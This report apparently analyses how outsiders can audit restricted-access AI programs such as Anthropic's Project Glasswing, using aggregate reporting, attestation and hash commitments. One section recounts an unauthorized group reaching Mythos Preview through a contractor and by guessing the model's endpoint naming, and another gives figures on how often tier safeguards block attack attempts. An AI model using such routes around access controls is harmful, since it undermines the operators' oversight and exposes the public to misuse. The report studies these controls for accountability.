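# How outsiders can check restricted AI access programs without seeing who is in them

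## Restricted-access programs and what outsiders need to check

A restricted-access program gives a dangerous AI capability to selected organizations or people, called participants, before or instead of the general public. The operator keeps a register, the confidential record of who applied, who got in, who did not, and why. An outsider is anyone who cannot see the register, including the public, most regulators, competitors and rejected applicants.

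Restricted-access programs became prominent in 2026, when AI models became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers chose not to sell them to everyone. In April, the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. The launch page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside partners by name and mentions more than 40 others only as a group. In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). OpenAI also runs restricted-access programs, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the US government a role in choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to some models.

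### Why cyber capability led to restricted access

A model that can find flaws in a large body of code is as useful to an intruder as to the code's owner, because exploiting a flaw and fixing it both start with finding it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general ability to understand and modify complex software, which suggests that a developer could not easily remove the dangerous capability and keep the rest. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026) reports that regulators and researchers around the world warned of heightened cyber risks from such models, but also said that access helps organizations find and patch their own weaknesses.

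A developer with reliable safeguards could release a model to everyone and block harmful requests. In its June announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for that, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either, so it chose who could use the model instead. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders privileged access to AI, distinguishes three options for access: promoting it, managing it, and denying it by default.

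Participants mostly gain time to patch flaws before other companies have comparable models. By June the first group had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Organizations outside the program had to rely on weaker tools or on their suppliers, so the choice of participants matters even to people who will never use the model.

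### Reasons for hiding participants and for naming them

The security argument for keeping the list of participants confidential is that publishing it would show attackers whom to target. Each participant holds credentials for a powerful model and, for a while, reports of unfixed flaws in its own systems. A full list would also reveal, by elimination, which organizations lack the tool. The threat is real. *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) describes foreign states that target American critical infrastructure and tolerate or enable attacks by others. Still, the argument is much stronger for a regional water company than for Apple or Google, which every attacker already knows about and which Anthropic named at launch.

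Customers also have commercial reasons to keep their participation private. A bank may not want clients or insurers asking what a flaw-finding model turned up. Governments have security reasons, since naming an agency as a user reveals something about its capabilities to adversaries. Names sometimes leak anyway. Capital Brief relayed a Financial Times report, based on an unnamed source, that NATO, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and companies including Okta and Samsung had joined the program. Anthropic had named none of them. Such leaks identify a few well-known participants but don't help the public judge the rest.

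But restricted access can also give companies a commercial advantage. A software company that has a better model than its competitors to search its products for flaws will ship safer products, and the competitors may not know why. Favoritism is a related worry. Before the US government stepped in, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who got their most powerful models and often included major enterprise customers, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Moving the decision to a government does not remove the problem. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* that the executive order left officials "a great deal of discretion" that they could use against companies.

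The public also has an interest in whether the right organizations have access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. The software vendor CloudEagle quotes a remark to Fortune by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report: "What about all the companies and all the countries that didn't get access?" Secrecy can cover participants' findings as well as their names. Glasswing's early confidentiality terms limited what participants could share. Quartz (2026) reported that US Representative Josh Gottheimer objected, saying no contract should stop an organization from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Anthropic loosened the terms in May, according to Tech Brew.

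The reasons for hiding participants' names do not justify hiding the admission criteria, which identify nobody, although an operator might reasonably withhold details of its vetting so that impostors cannot prepare for it. The White House has withheld more than that. In August 2026 it decided to share its framework for reviewing advanced models only with companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the secrecy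 benefits the big companies, which had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

### An invented program

This hypothetical case, including every number in the table, illustrates what outsiders would need. Suppose a company has received 900 applications for a restricted model and admitted 200 participants, in five sectors and 15 countries.

| Sector | Applicants | Participants | Share admitted |
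|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 150 | 40 | 27% |
| Water | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| Health care | 210 | 38 | 18% |
| Communications | 180 | 50 | 28% |
| Software vendors | 240 | 60 | 25% |
| Total | 900 | 200 | 22% |

The company says it has admitted the right organizations, treated applicants fairly and kept the model out of the wrong hands. These assurances are too vague for anyone to refute, so each must be restated as a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false.

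### Coverage

Coverage is the share of organizations with access among all those that ought to have it. A testable claim would be "On June 30, at least 15 percent of the organizations on list L had access." The claim is meaningless without the list, which supplies the denominator. Suppose an independent body lists 1,000 organizations that ought to have the model across the 15 countries, and 150 of the 200 participants are on it. Coverage is then 150 out of 1,000, or 15 percent. The 22 percent in the table is the admission rate, which leaves out every organization that never applied.

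A program's measured coverage depends heavily on who writes the list of those who need access. Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers (the people who look after shared code) will likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 participants in its program make up about one in a thousand. This is a harsh comparison, because Anthropic's estimate counts individuals as well as organizations and describes a future need. If the list included only organizations whose failure would harm more than 100 million people, the same participants might cover a large part of it.

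Governments have tried to write such lists, with mixed results. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the US National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed subway stations separately. Government inspectors found no assurance that the database included the truly critical assets. Congress then required a separate, classified list of priorities, which held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. Some states declined to nominate assets, and the agency in charge was among those who told auditors that the results were of little use.

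A classified list also doesn't help outsiders, because both the numerator and the denominator remain secret. The same problem applies to the list of "systemically important entities" that a 2024 presidential memorandum ordered. These are organizations whose disruption would cause cascading national harm. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that the list was to guide where federal help goes first. The government planned to keep it from the public, as the law firm Wiley noted in *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*.

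The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive offers a more usable basis for comparison. Member states had to list their "essential and important entities" by April 17, 2025 and must review the lists at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the application of Article 3(4) of Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2023). They must also tell the Commission how many entities are in each sector and subsector, under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art.1 — 6) — General Provisions*. If those counts were public, an outsider could compare the number of participating water companies with the number listed, without seeing any names. Somebody would still have to confirm that the participants were on the list, and a count of infrastructure operators would miss many of the software vendors whose code the operators run.

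### Selection fairness

Selection fairness means that the operator applied its stated criteria in the same way to all applicants. Outsiders can test this by checking that every applicant who met the criteria was admitted or queued under a stated rule, and that everyone who failed them was refused. This requires published criteria and data on refusals, because even a complete list of named participants leaves out equally qualified organizations that were turned away.

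In the invented program, water companies had an acceptance rate of 10 percent and communications companies had one of 28 percent. The gap could reflect bias, or water companies could have failed a security requirement more often. In the second case, even a fair process can reduce coverage of important organizations. *Asymmetry by Design* includes "low-maturity critical actors", which are critical organizations with weak defenses, among the defenders to consider. A breakdown of refusals by criterion would help distinguish the two explanations.

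The same goes for favoritism. Suppose 300 of the 900 applicants were already customers of the company, and the program admitted 120 of them (40 percent) and 80 of the other 600 (13 percent). Large customers may have better security teams, so outsiders need to compare the rates for customers and non-customers who met the same criteria. The operator of an invitation-only program can favor friends without rejecting anyone, so outsiders have no refusals to compare.

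An operator could be fair in this narrow sense and still consistently apply a bad criterion, such as a minimum annual spend. If the operator publishes its criteria, outsiders can at least criticize them.

### Misuse controls and completeness

Misuse controls are the vetting, monitoring, contract terms and revocation meant to stop participants, or people who gain access through them, from doing harm. A program can easily show that these controls exist on paper, but showing that they operated is much harder. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House framework calls for detailed logs of who accesses a model during a 30-day government review. Evidence that this control operated, rather than just being designed, would be complete logs and a record of what someone did when an unfamiliar account appeared in them.

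For the invented program, the company could make a testable statement such as "Between January and June the company vetted every participant before granting access, and investigated every alert within two days." A checker could draw 50 alerts at random and follow each from the first warning to the decision. If the company expelled nobody in six months, the participants may have behaved well, or nobody may have been looking for misuse. Controls can also work as designed and still miss a patient intruder.

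All of these checks depend on completeness, meaning that the checker sees every record. If the company hands over 640 of its 700 refusals and leaves out the 60 most embarrassing, the checker will reach the wrong conclusion even though every document is genuine. Studying the 640 files more closely will not reveal the gap. The checker needs records that the operator did not assemble for the check, such as application receipts, billing records or the model's access logs.

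### What the public, a regulator and a refused applicant each need

Members of the public need to know whether the systems they depend on are covered, whether the rules make sense, and whether someone independent has reviewed the controls. They don't need most participants' names. Totals by sector and country provide much of the information they need on the first point.

A regulator needs participants' names, at least for the organizations it supervises, and the power to demand records and question staff. Some authorities have part of what they need. When OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026, it shared their details with the US authorities, Hiru News reported. A hospital regulator in another country would have had no more access to those details than the public.

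Refused applicants have the most specific needs. A water company that was refused cannot tell from a 22 percent admission rate whether its own refusal was a mistake. It needs to know which criterion it failed and the evidence against it, and it needs an appeal to someone who can compare its file with those of applicants who got in. The person hearing the appeal has to see the names of those applicants, but the company does not.

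### Four tools and two ways to fail

Institutions that keep confidential lists, such as export licensing offices and surveillance courts, have faced the same demands for decades and have repeatedly used four tools to respond to them.

Published rules set out who may apply, what the operator looks for and what gets a participant removed. They let applicants predict the result and critics dispute the criteria, but they are not evidence that the operator follows them.

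Aggregate reporting means publishing totals and breakdowns without names, as in the table above. Outsiders can use these figures to calculate rates and compare periods, but they have to trust the operator unless somebody checks the figures.

Attestation is a signed opinion by an independent examiner, who sees the register, that a stated claim meets stated criteria. The outsider then trusts the examiner's competence and independence instead of the operator's honesty. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors were to monitor the safety of models rather than examine who got access to them.

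A cryptographic proof lets an outsider check some property of records without seeing them. One building block is the hash commitment, a short code computed from a hidden record and published so that anyone who later sees the record can detect a change.

Any of these tools can fail because the statement is false. The operator may ignore its rules or record refusals as withdrawals. An examiner may see an incomplete register, and a valid proof may be based on records that somebody falsified before committing to them.

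A tool can also fail by revealing a participant's identity. If the invented company broke down its 200 participants by sector and country, the table would have 75 cells, with fewer than three participants each on average. With 12 water companies and 15 countries, at least three countries would show a zero for water, and a "1" for a country with a single large water company would identify that company. Successive reports can also reveal a participant, since a total that rises by one can point to an organization that has just announced a new security project. A published rule can identify a participant too, if only one organization meets its criterion.

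Preventing one of these failures tends to make the other more likely. The company could protect the water companies' identities by combining water and power into one "utilities" row. That row would show 52 participants from 270 applicants, an acceptance rate of 19 percent, and outsiders would not learn that the rate for water companies was 10 percent.

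## Anthropic's Project Glasswing: a program with some named partners

Anthropic has named a few of Project Glasswing's participants and mostly given totals for the rest. It has explained what kind of organization it was looking for, but not precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it chose consistently.

### From invitations to applications

The program began on April 7, 2026. The eleven outside launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic described the other 40 or so participants only as organizations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". It offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay for the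 model, and promised a public report within 90 days.

The first update, on May 22, gave totals for the whole group and results from a few companies, including Cloudflare, which was not on the launch list. Anthropic said it could not yet describe partners' findings in full because publishing a flaw before users have installed the fix puts those users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold the flaws, but not the partners' names.

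On June 2, Anthropic announced a second group of about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. CyberScoop noted that the announcement came hours before President Trump signed the executive order on AI security. Anthropic said the group included industries that were poorly represented in the first, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Not all of the 150 were necessarily using the model, because each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company does not appear to have said how many did. If they all did, the eleven organizations named at launch make up about 6 percent of the program.

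A week after the expansion, Anthropic also offered participants an upgrade to a stronger model, Mythos 5, and released a version with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The US government suspended access to both models that month and by July 1 was about to restore it, as Kelley and DiMolfetta reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5's security abilities available through other companies' security products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

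The biggest change came on October 6, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program and kept the latter's name, as Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes. The Cyber Verification Program had given vetted security teams Anthropic's less powerful models with fewer blocks on security work. All three tiers of the merged program include Mythos models, and Glasswing members move into the least restricted tier. The table shows the tiers as of early December, when they also covered the newer Mythos 5.2, according to the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for applicants.

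| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized simulated attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
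| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| US government takes part in every review | No | No | Yes |

A freelance bug hunter with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for access to a Mythos model. In April, access was by invitation, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme.

### What participants may say about themselves

Glasswing's original terms required participants to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic said participants had asked for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if their involvement became known. Reuters reported the revised terms in May, and Quartz summarized them. Participants may now say that they belong to the program. They may also share findings, tools, advice and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public,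 as long as they leave time for fixes and publish nothing that attackers could readily use.

Anthropic had started telling participants about the new terms the week before Representative Gottheimer sent his letter objecting to the secrecy, so the letter probably did not cause the change. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* describes wider pressure from regulators and from rivals such as OpenAI and the French company Mistral, which were offering comparable models to organizations without access to Mythos.

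The new terms allow disclosure without requiring it, so the participants who disclose their access are not a representative sample. A security company gains customers by announcing its access. ArmorCode, for example, publicized its admission to the Cyber Verification Program in August (Lagonsin, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, 2026). A water company gains little from an announcement and may attract attackers. Counting public announcements would therefore overstate the share of technology vendors in the program.

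Press reports add a few more names. The Wall Street Journal reported that the first group included the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew. For the second group, the main source is the anonymously sourced Financial Times report that named NATO and Samsung. The Financial Times also named the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment messages. According to heise online's *Securing Software*, the report listed Germany, Switzerland, India, Japan and South Korea, along with other European countries that were not named. The five named countries are at most a third of the total Anthropic gave. The report is plausible and consistent with the official figures, but an outsider can't verify those figures with one anonymous source.

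### Coverage

Outsiders can confirm that the named companies take part, because several have discussed their results in public. They have only Anthropic's word for the size of the program, the sectors and the number of countries. Anthropic has not published a breakdown by sector, so outsiders can't tell whether "water" refers to one company or thirty.

Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for its estimate that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate or what counts as being affected. The estimate is most plausible for software vendors, whose code runs inside many other organizations. Few water companies or hospitals serve close to 100 million people, so Anthropic can't have required every participant to meet that figure and must have admitted some on other grounds.

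Outsiders can't work out what share of the organizations that need access have it, because Anthropic has published neither a full list of participants nor a list of the organizations it thinks should be included. Even a full list of participants would be hard to interpret, because the program also protects organizations that aren't in it. When a vendor fixes its product, every customer who installs the update benefits, and Quartz reported that large US banks were passing findings to smaller banks that had no access. How many more organizations the program protects depends on how quickly vendors release fixes and customers install them.

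Outsiders can spot gaps more easily. According to an Axios report cited by Tech Brew (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that helps protect the country's critical infrastructure, had no access to Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic has since acknowledged that the program fell short. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and started a separate program for the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. Companies rarely understate their own success, so this admission is more persuasive than the favorable estimates. However, it is a judgment about risk in general and doesn't identify the sectors Glasswing missed.

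### Selection fairness

Anthropic has given three main reasons for choosing a participant: the organization maintains critical software, a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, and it meets security requirements. In June, Anthropic added that future rounds would prioritize essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. It did not say how critical the software had to be or how it ranked qualifying organizations. Nor has it published how many organizations asked to join Glasswing, how many it turned away, or why.

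There may be no complete record of refusals from the early months. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, but an unanswered email or a conversation with a sales representative doesn't produce a formal refusal. An auditor comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would first have to decide who counts as an unsuccessful applicant.

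Outsiders can't tell from the named partners whether Anthropic showed favoritism in choosing them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud services through which participants can use Mythos Preview, so three of the eleven launch partners also help Anthropic sell its models. But all three maintain software that much of the world depends on, and any sensible list of critical software makers would include them. Borderline cases among the unnamed participants, such as a mid-sized vendor that was already a large Anthropic customer, would be more revealing.

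The merged program is easier to judge because applicants can see what evidence Anthropic wants. An established firm that carries out simulated attacks for clients can qualify for Red Team Access with any one of several credentials, such as recent credit for finding a publicly cataloged flaw or full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Smaller firms can qualify instead if they have been registered for at least a year, describe their services publicly, employ two certified testers and supply proof of recent work. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, and outsiders could check many of them too. If a firm with a public credential announced that Anthropic had rejected its application, anyone could at least confirm that the firm had met the stated evidence requirement.

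That would not prove unfair treatment, though, because Anthropic warns that meeting the evidence requirements doesn't guarantee approval. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed five broad factors that could count against an organization:

- the nature of its work
- whether Anthropic can confirm its identity and activities
- the legal environment it works in, including the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access
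- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
- the tier it wants

These are reasonable concerns, but they leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic said it takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations with mainly military customers, yet the press has named both the Pentagon and NATO as Glasswing participants. This may be consistent, since a cautious approach can still admit some military organizations, and a defense ministry differs from a contractor that serves one. To check, a reviewer would need to compare the Pentagon's and NATO's files with those of military suppliers that Anthropic turned down.

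Existing Glasswing members also have an advantage over newcomers, because they move into Specialized Access, the top tier, without new approval for current models. Any other organization that wants this tier must go through an in-depth review by Anthropic and the US government, show that it has authority to test critical systems, and explain which tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic tells applicants that most organizations defending critical infrastructure don't need the top tier, and that operating such infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for it. But it originally chose Glasswing members because their software was critical, and some might not meet the new test. Letting them keep their access avoids interrupting work on unfixed flaws, but it applies different rules to otherwise similar organizations.

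An organization that Anthropic refuses may reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. The help page offers no appeal to anyone outside the company. Applications now go through a single online portal, so Anthropic should be able to count applications, approvals and refusals for each tier. It could publish those numbers without naming anyone.

### Misuse controls and the April intrusion

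The best public evidence about Glasswing's early controls comes from a case in which they failed. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since launch day. Its members met in a private Discord channel, where they looked for information about unreleased AI models. According to Fortune's (2026) account of the Bloomberg story, one member's job at an Anthropic contractor gave the group a way in. The group then guessed the model's online location based on how Anthropic had named earlier models, which it knew partly from information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI systems.

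The Next Web reported that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the basic claim much stronger than an anonymous boast. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that the activity extended beyond those systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome.

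The intruders told a reporter about their access, and the public learned of it from the reporter's story. Anthropic did not say in its statement whether its own monitoring had already noticed anything. The group had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access when the story appeared, so either the monitoring missed them or nobody had yet acted on a warning. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. A group that shows its access to a journalist is probably more curious than malicious. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet, so the lack of similar reports since April is only weak evidence that nobody else got in.

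The case also shows a limit of checking the register. The intruders were not participants, had never applied, and came in through a contractor. An auditor could have confirmed that every organization on the list deserved its place and still missed them. To find them, the auditor would have needed logs of every account that used the model, including accounts belonging to Anthropic's suppliers.

Anthropic has since published detailed security requirements for the merged program. Organizations in the two higher tiers must confirm that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use, restrict outgoing network connections and protect logins against phishing. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so an outsider has to trust Anthropic, which partly relies on the participant's word. Software enforces some of the other rules. For example, if an organization exceeds its limit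 on users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. A participant could confirm that this works without seeing anyone else's records.

Monitoring is harder to assess. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, but organizations that already have an exemption for its most powerful models can use the program with no data retained. Anthropic does not state on the help page how many organizations are exempt or how it monitors them. It also has not said how many participants it has investigated or removed.

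Anthropic has published test results for the blocks built into each tier, which Todd summarizes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. In a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, the publicly available model refused at the first prompt every time. The safeguards in Defense Access stopped 46 of 50 attempts. Those in Red Team Access stopped none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but for many attacks the only protection is that Anthropic vets users and monitors what they do. Outsiders with approved access could repeat the test of the blocks but not the vetting.

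### A private company as gatekeeper

Axios described Anthropic and OpenAI as cybersecurity's new "kingmakers". Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but now they also depend on whether an AI developer lets them use its best model. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had that access from the first day. Restricted access also lets Anthropic earn money from a model it considers too dangerous to sell openly.

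Choosing participants in many countries also gives the company a role in foreign policy. Anthropic might regard the maker of a widely used operating system as the most important defender to equip, while a small country might put its own cybersecurity agency first. Both priorities are defensible, and whoever sets the criteria decides between them. Even if every choice so far has been good, no outside body approved the criteria, and a country that Anthropic leaves out has nobody to appeal to.

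Anthropic's main defense is that waiting would have been worse. It expected other developers to catch up within a year, and negotiating selection rules with governments and industry could have used up much of that time. Expanding in stages also let it check participants' security before giving them access and learn from the first group before adding the second. By May, some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up with the fixes, so admitting thousands of organizations at once might have produced more reports than anyone could handle.

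Some independent observers accepted this reasoning, including the software developer Simon Willison. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he judged the risks credible, partly because maintainers of major open-source projects were already receiving many valid AI-generated reports. He called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off", though he also noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity.

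Urgency justifies choosing the first 50 participants without a detailed rulebook, but it is a less convincing reason for withholding the number of refusals eight months later, since publishing a few totals would not delay anyone's access. At launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over large security projects like this one. Since October, it has shared the review of Specialized Access applicants with the US government, so a German or South Korean company that wants the least restricted tier now has to satisfy American officials as well as Anthropic.

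## Anthropic's vulnerability ledger: publishing proof before details

Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws its models find than about the organizations in Project Glasswing. Since May 22, 2026, it has kept a public ledger of flaws found in open-source software. Most entries reveal little about the flaw, but each includes a hash that should let Anthropic prove later what it had found. An operator could publish a hash of a confidential participant register in the same way, and the ledger gives some idea of how well that would work.

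### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. Anthropic's ledger uses SHA-3-512, a public standard whose codes are usually written as 128 hexadecimal characters. The same text always produces the same code, and changing one comma produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its code, or to find two texts with the same code.

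Suppose an operator wants to record now that it admitted a certain water company, but to name the company only later. It would take four steps (the codes here are invented and shortened):

1. It writes the record: "Alder Valley Water, admitted June 30, 2026."
2. It generates a long random value, 9f27c1..., and adds it to the record.
3. It runs the combined text through the hash function, gets 4be81d..., and publishes that code.
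4. A year later, it publishes the record and the random value. Anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result is 4be81d...

If the operator had changed the date to June 3, the codes would not match. But the check works only if someone else has kept a copy of the original code. If the only copy is on the operator's website, the operator can alter the record, compute a new code and replace the old one.

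### Why a hidden name needs a random value

Without the random value, an attacker could find the company's name by guessing. The attacker would take a list of, say, 20,000 companies, write out the record for each company and each day of the year, and hash all 7.3 million versions, which would take a laptop minutes at most. The version whose hash matched the published one would contain the company's name. If the operator had published a hash for every participant, the same search would also show which companies on the list were not participants.

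A random value makes this search hopeless. A 256-bit value has about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities for every combination of company and date. The operator needs a new value for each record, because otherwise the first one it reveals would expose all the others to guessing. It also has to store the values safely, since it can't prove anything about a record whose random value it has lost. Outsiders can still count the hashes, so a ledger with one hash per participant would reveal the size of the program.

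### What Anthropic publishes, and when

Anthropic first used this method for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that more than 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, so they could describe only a few. They published hashes for several of the others, including attacks on web browsers and a flaw in software that separates customers in the cloud, and promised to release each hashed document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They noted in a footnote that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents and that the file could be empty.

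The ledger that followed in May covers far more flaws and reveals them in stages, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Maintainers of the affected software get a private report and time to fix the flaw before the public sees the details.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | Hash and commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
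| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, type of flaw and identifier, usually with the full hashed text |
| Withdrawn before the details are public | Hash, commitment date and a "withdrawn" mark, struck through |

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. It may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, because somebody already knew about the flaw, or because an edit to the text produced a new hash and a new entry. If it withdraws the entry before revealing the details, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, so a corrected typo looks the same as a false alarm. This weakens a system meant to hold the company to its claims. For findings it has already revealed, Anthropic gives the date of the withdrawal and, if it recorded one, the reason.

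The hashed text contains no random value to prevent guessing. Anthropic's list of its contents includes the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it, but no random value. The full text of one revealed finding, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), doesn't contain one either. The identifier in that text ends in eight characters that look random, but eight letters and digits allow fewer than 3 trillion combinations, far too few to replace a proper random value.

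This probably does little harm, because an attacker would have to guess several paragraphs of technical prose word for word, and anyone who could do that would already know the flaw. A register of participants would lack this protection. If an operator copied Anthropic's format for entries consisting of a company name and a date, an attacker could quickly recover the list by guessing entries.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

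Alongside the ledger, Anthropic publishes a dashboard with totals for each step from discovery to repair. The table compares the launch figures with those that Anthropic (2026) published on November 2. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still reported the same totals for reports and patches on November 30.

| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
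| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |

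Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 (63 percent) skipped the outside review, so these figures do not form a funnel in which each number is part of the one above. Many skipped it because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that the unreviewed reports may include false alarms. It also calls all 5,087 flaws "disclosed", which can mislead. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, told a security mailing list the day after the launch that the word here means "reported to maintainers", not made public (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*).

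In the November figures, the outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. This rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, so it measures how often the model's findings are real, not how useful they are. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slower one. About 12 percent of the reported flaws had a patch by November, up from 6 percent in May.

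Three totals in the November update, including the number of flaws reported, were lower than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reports duplicated others. The ledger then had 1,654 entries marked as duplicates, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). In early October, Anthropic had said that maintainers had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. Adding the duplicates to the 3,225 that remained in November gives 4,879, so duplicates probably explain most of the drop.

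Outsiders could not have discovered this from the hashes, because two different descriptions of the same flaw have unrelated hashes, as would two different descriptions of the same company. The number of hashes is therefore an upper limit on the number of different flaws Anthropic has committed to, and the true number may be much lower.

### VulnCheck's checks

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the ledger with the dashboard and public records. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) found only 27 entries marked as fixed, although Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 public security advisories. Ten findings were still undisclosed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, and Anthropic had added nothing in almost three weeks.

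Garrity also noticed that CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was missing altogether. It was the only flaw that Anthropic had identified by its number in CVE, a shared international catalog of flaws, when it announced Glasswing. Garrity could spot the omission only because Anthropic had already publicized the flaw elsewhere. An outsider would have had no reason to look for a finding that hadn't been publicized.

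Garrity (2026) repeated the exercise in September, after Anthropic's first big update, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but only 202 ledger entries were marked as fixed. The separate CVE list had 70 CVE numbers, while the main ledger had 82. Garrity suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not reviewed it enough, though the mismatches alone can't show that.

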